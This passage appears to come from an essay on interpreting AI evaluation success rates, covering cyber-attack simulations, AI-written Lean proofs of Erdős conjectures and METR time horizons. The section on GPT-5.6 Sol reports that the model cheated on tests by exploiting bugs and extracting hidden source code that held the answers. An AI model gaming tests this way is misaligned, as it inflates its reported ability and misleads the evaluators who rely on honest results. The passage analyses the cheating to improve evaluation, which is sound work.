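Even with a 7% success rate, an attacker who could try ten times without penalty would succeed at least once about half the time. A company using the model to test its own network might need it to finish every time, but even with an 88% success rate, at least one test would fail in most sets of ten.

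Repeated failures are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A model with a 5% chance of finishing the simulation would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time. An evaluator would need 299 runs without a success to rule out, with 95% confidence, a success probability of 1% or more.

However, the attacker can fail without consequence only in the simulation. AISI's networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. On a defended network, one failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack. L would then be large for the attacker too, and the difference between 7% and 65% would matter a lot.

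### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, failed attempts do little harm beyond their cost, and a computer can check a success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

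A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra resolved three more. One of those three was Erdős's conjecture, dating from 1931, that if no two subsets of a set of n whole numbers have the same sum, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

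That disproof would be just as valid if Astra had found it once in a thousand attempts, because the checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture (or its negation) from Lean's standard axioms. A repair of the clock-change bug could pass the user's tests and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some dates, while a proof covers every case. Lean could still have a bug, or the formal statement might not match what Erdős asked. An AI system wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements, and Bloom reviewed them.

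Luck matters for estimating how often Astra will solve other problems. Two successes on 68 conjectures give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10% for its success rate. Even that interval assumes the conjectures are a random sample of hard problems, although Bloom picked them by taste and seven concern the same type of set. But the repeated attempts show that a low success rate across problems doesn't mean the individual successes were flukes.

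| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (the subset sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run counted only Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126. Excluding those original successes, Astra solved problem 74 in five out of five attempts and problem 126 in three out of three. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions to each problem include three distinct arguments, so Astra wasn't relying on a single lucky idea. Every success on the other three problems cost more than $300. If someone repeated the official run, Astra would probably solve the same two problems and score 3% again.

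Astra might still be able to solve some of the remaining conjectures. It failed all 172 attempts on 56 of them, but that is only about three attempts each. If it had a 20% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail all three about half the time.

A lower success rate makes each discovery more expensive. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Across all attempts, computing cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five solutions, partly because the researchers kept retrying problems that Astra had already solved and others that it never solved.

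Most announcements of AI discoveries don't allow this calculation. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI announced ten new results from an AI system, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Mathematicians can build on the correct proofs, but they can't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

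### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how an agent's success varies with the length of a task. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is the equivalent for an 80% chance.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's report. METR fits a curve through an agent's results to find these lengths. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the human time for a task, GPT-5's two figures imply a predicted chance of success of about

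σ(0.56 × log₂(h/t))

where σ turns a number into a probability, as before. The curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task, which may be enough for someone who can check the results and retry. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. That last figure stretches the curve too far to be trusted, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

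The 50% and 80% horizons can also change at different speeds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a big jump but with very wide error bars, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. But according to a comment in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, its 80% horizon was still about half an hour, much the same as that of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a user who needed 80% reliability had gained little.

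A 50% horizon doesn't show whether the agent always completes half the tasks of that length or completes each of them half the time. The answer is "somewhere in between", according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its runs on the mixed tasks, it would follow a first success with a second about 83% of the time, compared with 50% if it had an even chance on every task. The true figure may be a little lower, because METR usually runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six runs about half the time. Some of the tasks GPT-5 always passed may therefore be ones it would sometimes fail.

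These horizons describe self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on research tasks inside AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times human testers who know less about each task than someone who does the job every day, and who therefore take longer. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

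Even an average success rate from real work can mislead someone who needs a particular task done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. For someone who wants an agent to launch a training run, 35% is the better starting estimate.

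### Three horizons for one model

Cheating can affect a time horizon much more than luck does. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways.

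| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

Counting the runs as failures may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding them avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models.

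The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant one for a user, since an ordinary job has no hidden answer to extract. Someone assessing whether a model might get around its restrictions has good reason to count the exploits as evidence of that ability, but finding the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could do the work. Running the same test more times wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because Sol could cheat in those runs too. An evaluator could instead remove the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, so that each one produced a real success or failure.

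METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models continue to improve quickly on some tasks but do worse on those that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. How much that result counts against the models depends on how many designs they submitted. A research team that needs only one good design, and can recognise it, might reasonably keep asking models for more after ten failures but not after 300.
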